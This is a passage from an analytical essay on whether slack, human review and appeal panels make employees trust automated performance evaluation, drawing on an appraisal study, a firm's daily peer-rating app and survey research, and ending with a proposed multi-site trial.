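|---|---|---|---|---|
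| Trust in top management | 2.94 | 2.97 | 2.87 | 3.24 |
| Appraisals reflect my contribution | 3.56 | 3.30 | 3.48 | 3.57 |
| Good work leads to better pay and promotion | 3.05 | 2.98 | 3.19 | 3.64 |

The new appraisal raised trust by 0.32 points, about half a standard deviation, after adjustment for earlier trust, age, sex, length of service and general willingness to trust. Trust in the two groups had not been diverging in the five months before the second survey, which makes it more likely that the new system caused the difference.

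The size of the effect is very uncertain, because only 79 people gave usable answers to both surveys. Their answers are compatible with an increase of 0.03 to 0.62 points. One group had only 22 members and the other had 57. According to the text, the smaller group had the new appraisal, but the headings of one table reverse the numbers. The company also had high staff turnover. If employees who lost trust in management tended to leave before the third survey, the averages would not include them.

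It is also unclear why trust rose. People with a new appraisal thought appraisals only slightly more accurate than before, and about three-quarters of the gap between them and those still waiting came from a fall in the waiting group's ratings. Belief that good work leads to better pay and promotion rose much more. Mayer and Davis couldn't check whether the new system had led to higher ratings or raises, although management assured them that its policy on raises hadn't changed. If employees did get more money, that may have raised their trust, rather than the appraisal procedure itself.

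Trust barely changed among employees who hadn't yet had a new appraisal, although they probably heard about the system from colleagues. It took a meeting with a supervisor to change people's minds. Most workers will never meet an appeal panel, so having one may not reassure them, even though the experiment with a fictional loan applicant might suggest it would.

### A firm where colleagues rated each other every day

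The closest study of an automated system in use is *Recursive Impacts of Algorithmic Management on Trust and Employee Productivity* (2025), about an investment firm with nearly 2,000 staff, which Korogodsky calls FinPro. The study draws on interviews with 35 former employees, four interviews with management consultants, and published material about the firm.

FinPro's employees rated each other's strengths and weaknesses in an app, usually during or after meetings. Software combined the ratings into a profile of each person and sent managers signals about whom to promote or dismiss. The profiles also affected hiring, pay and work assignments.

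The rating quotas made errors likely. Each employee had to give colleagues 18 ratings a week, at least six of them negative. If everyone met the quota exactly, the average employee would receive six negative ratings a week however well everybody worked, which is the opposite of slack. One interviewee recalled scrambling on Friday afternoons to think of anything a colleague had done wrong.

The software also gave more weight to ratings from people with high "credibility". It fixed the founders' credibility at ten out of ten in every category, while new employees had little, even in fields where they were experts. If weight is proportional to credibility, a founder's rating counts as much as the combined ratings of five colleagues with a credibility of two.

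Employees responded by managing their ratings instead of their work. Some teams rehearsed meetings for weeks, and one interviewee described making clever remarks in front of influential people to raise his score. Another said, "We generally did not trust the data." Korogodsky concludes that the system also eroded trust between colleagues. He estimates, from interviewees' recollections rather than time records, that employees spent two days out of five on ratings and preparing for meetings.

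Managers at FinPro received the software's signals and took part in the decisions, so human involvement evidently wasn't enough to make employees trust the ratings. But this was hardly a test of human review as a protection, because the firm's culture encouraged managers to use the ratings rather than look for mistakes in them. The case also doesn't show whether an appeal panel or a smaller quota of negative ratings would have helped, because it includes no comparison between employees with and without these protections.

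Former employees may remember a firm less fondly than those who stayed. Korogodsky also chose FinPro as an extreme case and acknowledges that its unusual culture, not its software, may have caused the problems. FinPro tells its staff to "trust but verify", so trust there may already have been low. The case is better evidence of how a bad measure can destroy trust than of how often automated evaluation does so.

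### What surveys can establish

Surveys could compare many employers, but those that link oversight to trust need careful reading. In *An Algorithmic Management and the Paradox of the BANI World*, Szajczyk (2026) claims that organisations with transparent, explainable systems and human oversight have higher trust and perceived fairness. The paper combines a literature review with existing data from the OECD and AIM-WORK, a survey of European workers.

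The claim that human oversight raises employees' trust has weak support. Szajczyk uses the survey data to examine how common algorithmic management is and what problems accompany it, but discusses the hypothesis about trust only qualitatively. The OECD's figures couldn't have tested it anyway, because they come from managers rather than employees. A related hypothesis, that responsible practices help leaders lead well, is partly circular because the paper counts human oversight as both a responsible practice and an indicator of good leadership.

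A proper survey would also be hard to run because it would need a large sample. In the AIM-WORK data, only about 13 percent of EU workers reported that an automated system gave them rewards such as points or ratings, and 12 percent that one ranked their performance. A survey of 1,000 workers would find about 130 in the first group. If a fifth of those had a right to appeal, only about 26 people could be compared with those who had no such right.

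Even with a large survey, it would be hard to tell whether appeals raise trust, because employers that workers already trust may be more willing to offer them. Suppose 100 employers have the trust of 80 percent of their workers, another 100 have the trust of 40 percent, and appeals have no effect on trust. If 60 of the first group and 20 of the second offer appeals, average trust will be 70 percent at employers with appeals and 53 percent at those without, a 17-point gap that appeals did not cause.

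The bias can also make appeals look less effective than they are. If employers introduce appeals after a scandal, their workers may be less trusting than workers at employers without appeals, even though the appeals are helping.

A different problem arises when the survey asks workers to rate the procedure. *Leader-Member Exchange, Group- and Individual-Level Procedural Justice and Reactions to Performance Appraisals* starts from earlier findings that employees' relationships with those in authority are linked to how fair they consider a process. A warehouse worker who likes her manager may both trust the company and rate its appeal panel highly while knowing little about the panel. People who trust readily may also answer every question more generously.

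*Due process for non-union employees* studied 450 non-managerial employees. Those who saw their workplace's dispute system as credible, accessible and free of retaliation tended to think it fair, and those who thought it fair said they were more likely to use it. The same caution applies here because these are all employees' perceptions, and a general liking for the employer could produce the whole pattern.

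Asking workers which measures their employer offers, instead of how good those measures seem, would remove some of this bias. Surveying the same workers before and after a change would remove more, as it did at the plastics manufacturer. Neither method would fully separate the effect of appeals from that of a pay rise or a new manager introduced at the same time.

### Should an employer aim for trust at all?

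An appeal panel might raise trust without correcting many errors, since job seekers valued re-review about as much when the error rate was low as when it was high. An employer that wanted only trust might therefore choose a friendly panel that rarely reversed decisions instead of a wider guard band that nobody noticed.

The case against doing so is that trust can be misplaced. A worker who trusts an employer that won't act well may drop precautions she needs, such as photographing her deliveries or keeping a note of conveyor stoppages, and may accept a false warning because she assumes the software is right. Suppose this halved the share of wronged workers who appeal, from 20 to 10 percent. If 60 percent of their appeals succeeded, the correction rate would fall from 12 to 6 percent.

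A procedure that seems fair can also make a wrong result hurt more. Brockner describes a smaller group of studies in which people's view of themselves depended more on the outcome when the procedure was fair. A worker who was wrongly flagged and loses her appeal can blame the panel if it was obviously biased, but if it seemed fair, she may conclude that she is bad at her job.

One reply is that acceptance is valuable in itself. Disputes have to end, and someone who has had a chance to explain herself may worry less and work better with her manager afterwards, even if she lost. Listening to her is also a form of respect, whatever the outcome. And a panel can't correct errors unless workers trust it enough to appeal, which they won't do if they expect retaliation or a sham hearing. Trust in the panel may therefore increase the number of appeals, unlike misplaced trust in the score, which reduces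 it.

Another reply is that correcting errors may be the wrong standard. Pichler and colleagues explain that the theory behind due-process appraisals arose as a criticism of treating an appraisal like a test, with a true score that a good enough rater could find. If no such score exists, an employer can't earn trust by getting closer to it, and a fair procedure may be the best it can offer. This argument is persuasive for judgements on which even trained experts often disagree, such as how well someone handled a conflict, but not for factual questions such as whether a scanner was broken.

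The two aims conflict less if employers are clear about what workers are supposed to trust. An employer that admits its software is often wrong, and pays for a panel that considers each appeal seriously, may deserve trust in its integrity even though its scores deserve little. Problems arise when the panel's good reputation leads workers to believe the scores.

Employers could guard against this by telling workers the correction rate as well as how to appeal. If workers would lose trust on learning that the panel corrects only 12 percent of false flags, their trust depended on not knowing the rate. Trust might survive the disclosure. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) report in *An integrative framework* that people judge an institution more by the fairness of its procedures than by the fairness of its outcomes, although fair outcomes matter more for their satisfaction with the result. But that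 research concerns how fair people believe a procedure to be, and publishing the correction rate might change that belief.

### The missing trial

What nobody appears to have done is to introduce slack, human review and appeals at different times in different workplaces and measure the results. Researchers have long used differences between sites to study fairness at work. Greenberg (1990) collected 30 weeks of data on a temporary pay cut at selected manufacturing plants, covering ten weeks before it, ten during it and ten after it. A company with many similar warehouses could go further and choose the order of changes by lottery. With 24 sites, it could use four groups of six:

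| Group | Months 1–6 | Months 7–12 | Months 13–18 | Months 19–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | Slack | Slack and review | All three |
| B | None | Review | Review and appeals | All three |
| C | None | Appeals | Appeals and slack | All three |
| D | None | None | None | All three |

Comparing the other groups with group D in months 7 to 12 would show the effect of each measure alone. The next six months would show the effects of pairs of measures. In the last six months, all groups would have the same protections, so any differences the measures had caused between groups should shrink.

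Outside researchers should run the trust survey, so that managers never see a worker's answers. They should ask separately about trust in the employer and trust in the software. They could also look for behaviour that makes a worker vulnerable, such as reporting her own packing mistakes. People who leave during the trial should get the survey too, because otherwise measured trust could rise just because distrustful workers left.

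To measure error correction, auditors would investigate random samples of flagged and unflagged workers at every site, without knowing who had been flagged. The main result should be the number of undeserved warnings still in force per 1,000 workers, not the share of warnings that are wrong, because slack works by preventing flags. In the earlier example, the wider guard band would reduce undeserved warnings from about 49 to 24 per 1,000 workers before any appeals. Auditors should also count missed cases, since slack may increase them.

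The company should measure output in units per paid hour, including the hours that reviewers, panel members and appealing workers spend on cases. Otherwise a system could take up as much time as FinPro's without lowering measured output. The company should also record injuries and packing errors, in case workers under the stricter thresholds are faster only because they work less safely or carefully.

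Trust would be the hardest of these to measure precisely, because workers at the same site share managers and rumours. If researchers survey m workers per site, and a share v of the variation in trust lies between sites, the survey is worth only as much as one with this many unrelated workers:

effective number = total surveyed ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × v].

With 100 workers at each of a group's six sites and v at 5 percent, the group's 600 workers provide as much information as about 101 independent workers. That gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between two groups. At the plastics manufacturer, trust scores nine months apart had a correlation of 0.66 among employees without a new appraisal. If site averages are equally stable, adjusting for each worker's trust before the trial would lower the detectable difference to about 0.3 standard deviations. That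 is smaller than the effect Mayer and Davis found, but the trial could still miss a weaker effect, so 24 sites is close to the minimum.

The trial would withhold protections from some workers for up to 18 months, which is hard to justify if their jobs depend on the software. The company could limit the trial to warnings and have a person investigate every proposed dismissal at every site from the start. It should also cancel any false warning that the auditors find, after recording it. Cancelling these warnings would make the sites without protections look better than they are, but only slightly, because the auditors would examine a small sample. Platforms that have to follow the EU directive could not legally withhold the required reviews, so their trials would have to compare ordinary reviews with better ones.

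In the last six months, when every site has an appeal panel, the company could also test whether trust is warranted by publishing the panel's correction rate at a random half of the sites. If trust then falls where the rate is low and rises where it is high, workers had been judging the panel without the information they needed.
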